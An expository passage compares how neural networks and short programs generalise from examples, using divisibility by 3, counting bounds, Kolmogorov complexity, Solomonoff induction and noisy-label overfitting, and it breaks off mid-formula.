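# Overfitting in neural networks and in short programs: how each generalises from examples

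## The question, the terms and a small example

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies systems that work out a function from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the function. An example is an input paired with its correct answer, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a number with the word "true". The function should also answer correctly on inputs that were not among the examples, which researchers call generalisation.

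A neural network and a short program can both generalise from examples. A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. A search procedure finds the short program, which may be a single line of code, among many candidates. Both can reproduce the same examples without a mistake and still give different answers for nearly all other inputs. The question is why a network tends to give good answers close to its examples and poor ones far from them, why a short program that fits is often right at any distance, and where this contrast fails.

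Researchers divide their examples into training examples, which the learner sees while it adjusts itself, and test examples, which it has not seen before (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). Only the test examples show whether the learner has picked up a regularity or merely stored the answers.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds an offset, and puts every result through a simple bend. The most common bend is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one such bent layer computes

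f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the W's are the weights and the b's the offsets. Deeper networks repeat the step. The result, in Freeborn's description, is a surface made of many flat pieces joined at their edges, so that a network is quite literally a device for fitting curves.

Gradient descent sets the weights, which usually start at random values. It measures the network's total error on the training examples (the loss) and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, by subtracting a small step size times the slope of the loss for that weight. Thousands of repetitions bring the surface closer to the training answers.

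A learner overfits when it fits the training examples in a way that fails on new ones. The *Generalization* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* defines overfitting as fitting closer to the training data than to the underlying distribution, the source of both the training examples and new ones. François Chollet gives a simple example in *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025). If the word "cherimoya", a fruit, occurs in only one training text, and that text is negative in tone, a network may put a heavy weight on the word and classify every later text about cherimoyas as negative.

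Chollet also describes an extreme case in which he shuffles the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that they no longer relate to the pictures. A fairly small network's training error still falls, but its performance on pictures held back from training does not improve at all. The network has stored particular inputs with their labels, much as a lookup table does.

### Two meanings of "interpolation"

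Much of the literature uses "interpolation" in two senses. For statisticians who study models with zero training error, a model interpolates when it fits every training example perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this sense in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, where "benign interpolation" means a perfect fit that still generalises well. In numerical analysis, interpolation means drawing a curve through given points and reading off the values in between. The two senses are confused often enough that an online notebook, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*, includes an apology to readers who came looking for the curve-drawing sense.

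"Exact fit" is a clearer name than "interpolation" for zero error on the training examples. "Interpolation between examples" can then keep its everyday meaning of predicting a new case by blending or copying the answers of nearby training cases. Extrapolation is the opposite, predicting cases outside the range or kind of the training examples. A network or program that fits its training examples exactly may succeed or fail at either.

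In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use a stricter, geometric definition of interpolation, which requires a new case to lie inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. For single numbers, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest. For inputs made of many numbers, such as pictures, new cases almost never fall inside. If examples are drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, a new one is likely to land in the hull only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples, or some 11 trillion for d = 100. Even after Balestriero and colleagues reduced the pictures in three standard collections to 30 numbers each, at most 22% of the test pictures lay inside the hull.

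Image classifiers extrapolate nearly all the time by this definition, and they still perform well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a poor indicator of how a model will perform. Nearness is a looser idea but more useful, because a new photograph of a cat can lie outside the hull and still be close to several cat photographs in the training set.

### Choosing among hypotheses that fit

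Examples alone never determine the right answers for other cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that for any data, any number of functions fit perfectly but behave differently on unseen cases. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of these functions over another. Some biases are restrictions, which exclude functions beforehand. For example, a learner that can only draw straight lines will never return a curve. Other biases are preferences, which rank the functions without excluding any.

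*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a high-order polynomial to illustrate a preference for lower-order terms. Training penalises each coefficient, more heavily for higher powers of x. When the points lie on a straight line, the higher-order coefficients stay at zero and the learner returns the line, even though the polynomial could fit almost any set of points.

Another possible preference is for short hypotheses. A hypothesis's description length is the number of bits needed to write it in a stated language. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that produces the hypothesis. No general method can compute it, but the length of any program that produces the hypothesis is an upper limit. For networks, Wilson uses the size of the file that stores the network as a practical measure of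 description length. The language has to be stated because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, one can always choose an encoding that makes a given short hypothesis long.

### A worked example: divisibility by 3

The training examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, each labelled "true" if it is divisible by 3 and "false" otherwise. The true cases are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. The test examples are the numbers from 21 to 40, and the true cases among them are 21, 24, 27, 30, 33, 36 and 39. Divisibility by 3 is the intended rule, meaning the function that whoever supplied the examples had in mind, and the learner does not know it. There are 2²⁰ ways to label the twenty test numbers, a little over a million, and all of them are compatible with the training examples.

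The nearest-neighbour rule, one of the simplest learners, stores all the examples and gives each new number the answer of the closest stored one. It makes no mistakes on the training numbers. For every number above 20, however, the closest stored number is 20, whose answer is "false", so the rule answers "false" all twenty times and gets 7 wrong.

The second candidate is a program, a Python expression that lists the true cases:

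`x in(3,6,9,12,15,18)`

It is 20 characters long and also fits the training examples exactly. Although it is code, it has only memorised those examples. It answers "false" for anything not on its list, so it gets the same seven test numbers wrong.

The third candidate is `x%3==0`, which is true when division by 3 leaves no remainder. It has 6 characters and gets none of the test numbers wrong, nor any other whole number. At eight bits per character its description length is 48 bits, against 160 for the list. (Python also accepts `x%3<1`, which is one character shorter and means the same; none of the comparisons here depends on the difference.)

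The distance between 20 and 40 only partly explains why the nearest-neighbour rule fails. If 9 is removed from the training set, the rule gets 9 wrong too, because 8 and 10 are both false. Being close to a number is no guide to whether 3 divides it. If the question had been whether a number is greater than 10, copying the answer from 20 would have been right for every number above 20. Recognising handwritten digits is more like this second question, since a slightly altered 4 is usually still a 4.

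What counts as close also depends on how the learner receives its input. If the nearest-neighbour rule receives each number's remainder after division by 3 instead of the number itself, 21 coincides with 3, 6 and 9, and the rule gets the whole test right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports the same effect in a network with five hidden layers. Trained on sin(x) for x between −π and π, the network failed outside that interval. When the input is the pair (sin x, cos x), every new x falls on the circle that the training examples already cover, so extrapolation becomes interpolation between examples. But whoever chooses that pair, or the remainder, has already supplied most of the answer.

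Without such help, some networks cannot represent the intended rule. If a network receives x as a single number and uses the bend max(0, z), its output consists of finitely many straight pieces. Beyond the last bend, the output is a single straight line, which cannot keep switching between true and false at every third number forever. Other combinations of network and input can avoid this limit.

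So far the shortest of the three candidates has also been the right one, but that depends on the number of examples. If the training set contains only the numbers from 1 to 5, the only true case is 3, and the expression `x==3` fits every example. At 4 characters it is shorter than the intended rule, so a learner that always takes the shortest program would choose it, even though it is wrong at 6, the next multiple of 3.

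Once 6 is added to the training set, `x==3` no longer fits. Storing both exceptions as `x in(3,6)` takes 9 characters, so the 6-character rule is now shorter. Each further multiple of 3 widens the gap, because it lengthens the list but not the rule.

| Training numbers | Expression that stores the true cases | Characters | First number it gets wrong | Characters in `x%3==0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
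| 1 to 5 | `x==3` | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 to 6 | `x in(3,6)` | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 to 20 | `x in(3,6,9,12,15,18)` | 20 | 21 | 6 |
| 1 to 100 | a list of all 33 multiples | 101 | 102 | 6 |

A preference for short programs thus helps only once there are enough examples to make a memorised list longer than the rule. That number depends on the language. Without the remainder sign, Python would need something like `x==x//3*3` for the intended rule (divide by 3, drop the fraction, multiply by 3 again, and compare with the original number). That is 9 characters, the same as the list after six examples, so the rule would be shorter only after the number 9 had appeared among the examples.

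### Three views

Researchers disagree about how far a toy case like this one applies to networks and programs in general. Chollet argues, in the May 2017 Keras Blog post *The limitations of deep learning* and again in the *Future of AI* chapter of his textbook, that networks generalise by interpolating between examples. He thinks this suits perception, but that exact step-by-step reasoning also needs programs, which a search procedure should find with the networks' help. Zach Furman, who writes on the theory of deep learning, defends the hypothesis that training a network is itself a workable search for simple programs, with gradient descent assembling them in the weights from reusable parts. A third view is that the preference among hypotheses matters more than whether they are written as weights or code. Wilson comes close to this view when he argues that a flexible set of hypotheses with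 a mild preference for simple ones explains good generalisation in many kinds of model, including networks.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the disagreement. Mathematical proofs establish when a short program that fits the examples is seldom wrong, and how much an exact fit reduces accuracy when some of the training answers are errors. Measurements on networks indicate which functions they tend to learn. Some experiments give identical examples to a network and to a program search, and other studies examine programs that passed every example but were still wrong. Researchers have also looked inside small networks for the procedure that produces the answers, or tested whether large models have learned the structure that their training data came from. Finally, people have entered both networks and program searches in competitions built on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles. In each puzzle, a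 solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input.

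## Why a short program that fits is seldom wrong, and why the language matters

In the worked example, a single case picked by hand, the shortest expression was also the intended rule once there were enough examples. *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth, is named after the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation, and its proof explains why this tends to happen. The proof relies on there being few short programs, and on a program with a high error rate being unlikely to fit many examples. After enough examples, probably no short program with a high error rate still fits them all.

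### The counting bound

Suppose a source produces examples at random and independently, and the test cases will come from the same source. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. We call a hypothesis bad if its error is above some level ε, such as 5%.

A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and n examples in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 5%, the chance that it fits 100 examples is below 0.6%. This bound is enough when testing one hypothesis written down in advance, but a search tries many candidates, and some bad ones may fit all the examples by luck.

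The number of candidates limits how much luck can do. There are 2^k different strings of k bits, so at most 2^k hypotheses have a description of that length. The probability that at least one bad hypothesis among them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

2^k · (1 − ε)^n

Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), this is at most 2^k · e^(−εn). Setting that quantity equal to a small number δ, the accepted risk of being misled, and solving for ε gives

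ε = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-bit hypothesis that fits all n examples has an error no greater than this bound. The bound holds regardless of how the hypothesis was found.

The expression `x%3==0` is 48 bits long. There are about 281 trillion strings of that length. This count includes shorter expressions, because Python ignores trailing spaces. The bound depends on the natural logarithm of the count, which is 33.3. For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, n must be at least (33.3 + 4.6) / 0.05, or 758 examples.

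| Hypothesis | Bits | Examples needed for 5% error at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| `x%3==0` | 48 | 758 |
| The list of six true cases | 160 | 2,311 |
| A program of 300 characters | 2,400 | 33,364 |
| A network with a million 16-bit weights | 16,000,000 | about 222 million |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 184 examples to each row. Program length matters more, since each extra bit adds about 14 examples at this error level.

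The derivation holds even if the intended rule is long. In that case, probably no short program will fit the examples, and the person searching will notice. The derivation also holds whether the description is code or a list of weights, which favours the view that the preference among hypotheses matters more than their form. However, the language must be fixed before the examples arrive.

The counting bound also requires the test cases to come from the same source as the examples, and the worked example broke that condition by training on 1 to 20 and testing on 21 to 40. If the examples are random numbers up to a million, the bound covers only other numbers up to a million. A program that follows a rule up to some point and then departs from it usually has to specify that point, which makes the program longer. This is a reason to expect short programs to stay correct beyond the range of the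 examples, but the counting bound does not guarantee that they will.

### Compressing a trained network

The figure of 222 million examples comes from writing out every weight in full. Any shorter description will do if one can rebuild the network from it. With a 100,000-bit description of the same network, about 1.4 million examples would be enough.

Large networks seldom fit their examples exactly, so researchers use a version of the bound that allows for training errors. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give it as

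true error ≤ training error + Δ · √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for an error rate. The square root makes this version more demanding. To keep the gap between training error and true error below five percentage points, even the 48-bit program needs about 7,600 examples.

For years such bounds were vacuous for networks, meaning that they could not rule out an error as bad as guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts the progress since then. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound in 2017 for a three-layer network with randomised weights, trained on handwritten digits. Zhou and colleagues later used off-the-shelf compression to obtain one for networks trained on more than 1.2 million photographs. Language models were harder because the first approach treated whole documents as the examples, and a modern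 model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the bound then required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined its performance. Bounds that treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate example have more examples, and they worked with weights rounded to four bits each.

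Qiu and colleagues make more progress by describing how the network was trained. A teacher model learns from real text, and a student model learns from the teacher. At each step, the student generates many possible batches of training text from its current predictions, using a random-number generator with a known starting value. An acceptance rule picks one batch so that the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The student's description contains only the number of the batch chosen at each step. Anyone with the same starting weights and the same generator can use these numbers to replay the training. A step adds few bits to the description when the student and teacher already agree, however large the network or unpredictable the text.

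This method can describe a language model trained on twenty tokens per weight, roughly the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computation, in about one bit per weight, or one bit for every twenty tokens of training text. The bounds it gives are the tightest so far for models with a billion weights. They are tighter even than those from rounding each weight to four bits would be if the rounding lost no accuracy. Larger models need fewer bits per weight. At a fixed level of performance, they also have shorter total descriptions, despite having up to a hundred times more weights.

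The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a trained network is, and a network can count as a short hypothesis in the sense the proof requires. However, the guarantee covers the student, which is a close copy of an ordinarily trained model, rather than the model itself. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* raises the same objection to earlier compression bounds. Qiu and colleagues usually calculate the length of the description without producing it, because the encoding could take exponentially long. Like every bound of this type, theirs applies only to new text from the same source.

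### Three examples

People and some program searches often find a rule from three examples. The counting bound cannot explain this. With n = 3 and 99% confidence, the term ln(1/δ)/n alone is about 1.5, so the bound allows an error rate of 100% for a hypothesis of any length. Passing three tests is weak evidence even for a single hypothesis chosen in advance. A hypothesis that is right on only 21% of cases would pass all three almost 1% of the time, so at this confidence three passes rule out only error rates above about 78%.

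Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, work through a puzzle of this size. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0? About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three examples, and they are evenly divided among the nineteen possible answers. Most people guess f(x) = x and answer 0. But the function

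x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19,

fits equally well, because the product vanishes at all three examples, and it returns 9.

Belonging to a small family of functions is not a reason to prefer f(x) = x to its rival. The function f(x) = x is one of the 361 functions of the form ax + b, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the rival also belongs to a family of 361, the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second family seems contrived only to someone who already finds the first more natural.

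Python does separate them by length. The first function is `x`, which takes one character, and the second is `(x+(x-4)*(x-8)*(x-11))%19`, which takes 25. The order would be reversed in a language that had a one-character name for the second function and no direct way to write the first. A search that succeeds after three examples therefore does so because the intended rule is among the very shortest programs in the language used. High-level languages make loops, arithmetic and named functions short to write, and their designers gave brief names to the operations that people use most. Puzzle setters draw on the same operations, an overlap that no theorem about program length can establish.

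### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor

Theorists in the 1960s tried to define length without relying on a particular choice of operations. They began with a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given a description of that computer. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x.

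A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The complexity K_U(x) is uncomputable because finding it would mean deciding which shorter programs eventually print x and which run forever.

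Ray Solomonoff built a predictor on this idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. The predictor uses all programs at once, giving each a starting weight of about 2^(−k), where k is the program's length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. It predicts the next item in a sequence by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. When the item arrives, the predictor multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave the item, so the weights of programs that ruled it out drop to zero.

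Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the guarantee. Charge a predictor log₂(1/p) bits for each item, where p is the probability that it gave to the item that actually came. A correct forecast made with certainty costs nothing, and an even guess between two outcomes costs one bit. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence is a sum over all programs, so it is at least the starting weight w of any one program times the probability which that program gives to the sequence. Taking logarithms,

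total cost of the mixture − total cost of the program ≤ log₂(1/w)

The difference is called the regret. For a program with weight 2^(−k) it is at most k bits, however long the sequence runs.

This guarantee doesn't assume a random source, so it covers cases that the counting bound leaves out. Suppose that the numbers 1, 2, 3, … arrive in order, and that the predictor must say whether each is divisible by 3 before it learns the answer. The predictor uses a mixture of six-character Python expressions, each weighted by 2^(−48). The expression `x%3==0` is always right and has zero log loss, so the mixture's total log loss is at most 48 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the right answer a probability of one half or less, so it can go wrong at most 48 times in the endless series. The nearest-neighbour rule goes wrong on two of every three numbers, however long the series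 runs.

The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur, so twenty correct forecasts in a row do not prove that the twenty-first will be right.

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor over all programs. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, an outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor and choosing against it, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence. Practical program searches therefore use a restricted language and a time limit.

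### The price of changing language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine U, but only to a limited extent. If U and V are both universal, someone can write an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Any program for V then runs on U with the interpreter placed in front of it. So there is a constant c, the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed, such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

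This is the invariance theorem. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the theory behind it in the 1960s. Because the constant does not grow with x, many theorists conclude that the choice of language hardly matters.

McAllester (2020), in *Representing Functions with Programs*, a set of lecture slides, applies the theorem to Python and assembler, a notation close to the processor's own instructions. If h is a Python program and I is a Python interpreter written in assembler, then

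length of I(h) in assembler = length of h in Python + length of I in assembler

Apart from the interpreter, assembler offers just as good a preference among hypotheses as Python. McAllester adds, however, that everyone knows the choice of language matters and that Python is clearly better.

The counting bound shows how both can be true. Suppose, generously, that an interpreter takes only 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits. Put in front of a 48-bit expression, it raises the number of examples needed for 5% error from 758 to about 1.1 million. With a billion examples, the same 80,000 bits would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the error bound. The constant is negligible for someone with a billion examples and overwhelming for someone with a thousand. (It is also only an upper limit. A test for divisibility by 3 takes a few lines of assembler and needs no Python interpreter. The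 full price falls due when a program relies on much of what Python provides.)

A small constant can matter too. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if the complexities of a hypothesis on two machines differ by at most c bits, its starting weights in the two versions of Solomonoff's predictor can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10.

### Loops and circuits

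The ability to repeat an instruction makes an especially large difference between languages. Divisibility by 3 is again an example, this time with the number written in binary. A program can read the digits from left to right and keep a running remainder r, which starts at 0. For each digit b, it replaces r with the remainder of 2r + b after division by 3. For six, written 110, the remainder goes from 0 to 1, then back to 0, and stays there, so six is divisible by 3. The program is one line inside a loop, and its length is the same whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand.

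A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which combines two signals into one. Signals pass through it once, with no loop, so carrying out the same method takes a separate copy of the remainder step for each digit. A circuit with ten copies handles numbers up to 1,023 and has no input for an eleventh digit. Any circuit for this task must grow with the number of digits. Changing any digit of a multiple of 3 adds or subtracts a power of two, which is never a multiple of 3, so every digit affects the answer and needs a wire into the circuit. Joining n wires into one output takes at least n − 1 two-input gates.

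An ordinary layered network is a circuit in this sense. It has a fixed number of inputs and layers, and training adjusts each layer's weights separately. Suppose one copy of the remainder step takes 200 bits to describe and the numbers have 64 digits. Writing out all 64 copies takes 12,800 bits, and the counting bound then requires about 178,000 examples for the usual 5% error and 99% confidence. In a language with an instruction for "repeat this 64 times", the same circuit takes only a few bits more than 200 to describe, and about 3,000 examples are enough.

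### The shortest network that fits

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, used this observation to prove that a network can inherit the good behaviour of a short program. They define a small programming language with whole-number variables, addition, comparisons, simple if-statements and loops. Then they translate each kind of statement into network layers that use the bend max(0, z). A test for whether a whole number z equals zero, for instance, becomes

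max(0, z + 1) + max(0, z − 1) − 2 · max(0, z)

which is 1 at zero and 0 at every other whole number. For a loop, they stack identical copies of the layers for its body, as many as the loop could ever need, and add a switch that leaves the variables unchanged once the loop should have ended. The network may become enormously deep. Its description hardly grows, because their notation for networks includes a sign for repeating a block a given number of times.

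A program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B translates into a network whose description length is at most a constant times L³V² log B. Chatterjee and Sudijono then use a counting argument much like that of Blumer and colleagues. The shortest network, in this notation, that fits n random examples produced by the program is no longer than the translated program, which also fits them. Few networks are this short, and any two of them that often disagree are unlikely to agree on all n examples. The expected error of the shortest network is therefore at most a constant times L³V² ln B / n.

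Their main illustration is primality. A program can test whether a number is prime by multiplying every pair of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. In their language this takes 11 statements and 9 variables. The shortest network that fits n random examples from the numbers up to N has an error of order ln N / n, even though no definition of a prime is supplied. A low error rate alone would not be impressive, because only about one number in ln N is prime, and a network that always answers "no" is wrong only that often. For the shortest network to do better, n must be well above (ln N)².

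The hidden constants are large. For this program, L³V² alone is 107,811. If the remaining, unspecified constant is 1, the bound requires about 600 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 1% on numbers up to a trillion. That is less than a tenth of a percent of those numbers, so the result is far from memorisation. But for numbers up to a million, the bound would require more examples than there are numbers. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect that a more careful analysis would tighten the dependence on L and V.

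In Python, `x>1 and all(x%i for i in range(2,x))` tests for primes in 36 characters, or 288 bits. By the simple counting bound, only about 20,000 examples are then enough for a 1% error. The intended rule and the style of proof are the same in both cases, so almost all of the difference in the number of examples comes from the language and how tightly each proof accounts for length.

The theorem assumes that someone has found the shortest network that fits. Gradient descent does not search for that network, and Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no method that does. They show that a network only slightly longer than the translated program would also generalise, and that a weaker guarantee holds when some of the training answers are wrong. They also say that the result does not extend to inputs longer than those in training. The theorem establishes that networks which behave like short programs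 exist and that a preference for short descriptions would select them. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training has such a preference.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) comes closer to ordinary practice, because most large networks are trained with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Musat considers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and restricts their weights to a fixed set of values. He proves that, for a complicated function f, the smallest total weight such a network needs to compute f is proportional to K(f) / log₂ K(f). The logarithm appears because each non-zero weight stores information mainly through its position among the zeros. Keeping the weights small therefore means keeping the program short. Again, the result concerns only the best possible network, and Musat leaves open whether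 training gets near it. It also applies only to looped networks. Most networks in use are not looped, although a language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back gains another kind of loop.

### Can a language make anything short?

All of these results measure length in some language, and critics object that one can choose a language to make any hypothesis short. Suppose someone extends Python with a function `t` that returns "true" for 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 and "false" for everything else. The memorised list from the worked example can now be written as `t(x)`, which has 4 characters, so it is shorter than the 6-character rule and fits the numbers from 1 to 20 equally well. The extension takes about 32 characters of ordinary Python, so the constant in the invariance theorem is tiny but still large enough to reverse the choice. Once 21 is added to the examples, the list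 needs a correction such as `t(x)or x==21`, and the rule is shorter again.

Sterkenburg notes that if two machines are fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per item vanishes as a sequence grows longer, but if one particular sequence is fixed first, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes. Ebtekar and colleagues report a related result that Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015: on sequences of any given length, some version of Solomonoff's predictor will make whatever forecasts one wants. Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's guarantee depends on simplicity. The proof of the regret bound needs only that every program has some positive weight, so it still holds if long programs receive more weight than some short ones.

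In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that two defences of the predictor conflict. The first, a common one, is that the influence of the language fades as data accumulate. The second answers the complaint that the predictor is uncomputable by pointing to approximations that a computer can run. Neth shows that these approximations do not always converge with one another, so the influence of the language need not fade for them.

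Some theorists accept only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) calls this normal practice in the field. This is safe, but these conclusions contain an unspecified constant, which makes them uninformative when there are only three examples, or twenty. Other theorists hope to identify "natural" machines that exclude contrivances such as `t`. Hutter listed this as an open problem in 2009, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) still offers only a partial answer.

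Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length from an "information vantage point" instead of searching for a neutral language. This measure leaves out everything the learner already has. For a program on a networked computer, that includes the installed languages and libraries and whatever it can download with a short command. A hypothesis is then simple if the learner needs little additional information to specify it. In the three-example puzzle, a learner that has ordinary mathematics can settle on f(x) = x after the first example. It can't single out the rival function until it has seen all three, because the rival's definition includes the numbers 4, 8 and 11.

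Ebtekar and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's predictor, given this background, does worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other's code already contains information about the data that the background lacks. This holds up to a constant that depends on the reference computer. They also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing. The contrived function `t` contains such information because whoever wrote it had already seen the answers. This reply explains why Python is a reasonable choice for people who set problems for one another. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative would do much better, and they acknowledge that this does not show the forecasts will be right.

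Another reply doesn't depend on which language is natural. Sterkenburg (2026) is sceptical about Solomonoff but defends a preference for simplicity as a means to an end in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. To make the training error a reliable sign of the true error, a learner has to limit the number of competing hypotheses or penalise more flexible families. This holds whether or not the truth is simple. The counting bound likewise holds in every language, including the one with `t` in it, provided that nobody chose the language after looking at the examples. It is useful less often in an unsuitable language, because there may be no short program that fits the examples.

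Designers of program searches can therefore use any language, as long as they choose it before seeing the examples. Much of their skill lies in guessing which operations the intended rules will use. Each added operation shortens some rules but also allows new wrong programs that fit the examples, an effect that experiments with richer grammars have measured.

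## What happens when the data contain errors and the model must fit them all

The proofs about short programs mostly assumed that some short program fits every example. One wrong label can make that assumption false. If somebody labels 7 as divisible by 3, the expression `x%3==0` no longer fits every example, and a learner that must fit them all has to add an exception or use a different rule. Researchers call such errors label noise. How much they harm predictions on new cases depends on how the learner fits them, and theorists have proved nearly the same results for programs and for networks.

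### The classical advice and double descent

Textbooks advise against fitting noise. For example, a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through all of them, but if the points contain errors, it may swing far above and below the true curve in between. *Fitting Elephants* (Mitra, 2021) describes the traditional practice as using fewer parameters than measurements and leaving some error on the training examples.

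Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, fit every example, and still predict well. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reconciled this with the older advice to limit a model's size by describing a pattern they named double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new cases first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit all the training examples, and then falls again. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that label noise makes the peak higher. Linear regression offers a simple explanation. When there are exactly as many parameters as examples, only one setting of the parameters fits all the examples, errors included, and its predictions can swing wildly as a result. With more parameters, many settings fit, and the learner can choose one with small weights, whose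 predictions swing less.

A model that fits the data exactly can even approach the best possible predictions. Mitra's example is a method that averages the labels of the nearest training examples, with weights that grow without limit as the distance to an example shrinks to zero. At a training example, that example's own label outweighs all the others, so the curve passes exactly through it. A short distance away, the prediction is again an average of several labels. The curve therefore looks like a good fit with a narrow spike at each wrong label, and the spikes matter less as the number of examples grows.

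### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learners by what happens to their error as the number of noisy examples grows without limit. They compare it with the best possible error. If 10% of all labels are wrong at random, including those in the test, even someone who knows the rule will disagree with 10% of the test labels. Overfitting is benign if the learner's error tends to this minimum, catastrophic if it becomes no better than guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. (When the learner predicts a quantity instead of a category, catastrophic means that the error grows without limit.)

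Mitra's weighted average overfits benignly, while the polynomial and regression at the double-descent peak overfit catastrophically. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives tempered overfitting, because errors at the two endpoints of each segment affect the whole segment, however close together the endpoints are.

A small change to a learner, or a different measure of error, can move the learner from one class to another. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) examines a family of weighted averages much like Mitra's. At one sharpness of the weights, the overfitting is benign. With sharper weights, each prediction depends on only a few neighbours, whose labels are sometimes all wrong, and the overfitting becomes tempered. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023) studied the network with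 the smallest weights that exactly fits noisy data with one input variable. Where two points with different labels lie very close together, the network produces a tall spike. Because of these spikes, the overfitting is tempered when measured by average absolute error but catastrophic when measured by average squared error.

Mallinar and colleagues trained an image network in the ordinary way to tell photographs of animals from those of vehicles, after flipping some of the training labels. As they added examples, the network's error on correctly labelled test pictures settled near the share of flipped labels, so the overfitting was tempered. Proofs of benign overfitting in networks mostly require each input to contain more numbers than there are training examples. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a result that requires more than about n² log n numbers per input for n examples,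 which is several million for a thousand examples. When each input is a single number, overfitting in the same kind of network is only tempered.

All exact fits have the same training error, zero. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that they also store the same amount of noise. If each label is wrong independently with probability L, recording which ones are wrong takes

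H(L) = −L log₂ L − (1 − L) log₂(1 − L)

bits per example, or 0.469 bits at L = 10%. Any model that reproduces all the labels contains that much information about the errors. Learners differ in how much of it affects predictions on new inputs. In Nikolaou's test problem the lowest possible error is 15%, and five learners each fitted essentially all of the 4,096 noisy examples. A decision tree's error was 13 percentage points above the minimum, and a random forest's was half a point above it. A learner that used its memorised labels only for exact repeats, and otherwise took a majority vote among relevant examples, came within a tenth of a point.

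### The shortest program that fits every error

Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, proved that a learner which always takes the shortest program that fits is tempered. With independent label noise L, its error tends to

2L(1 − L)

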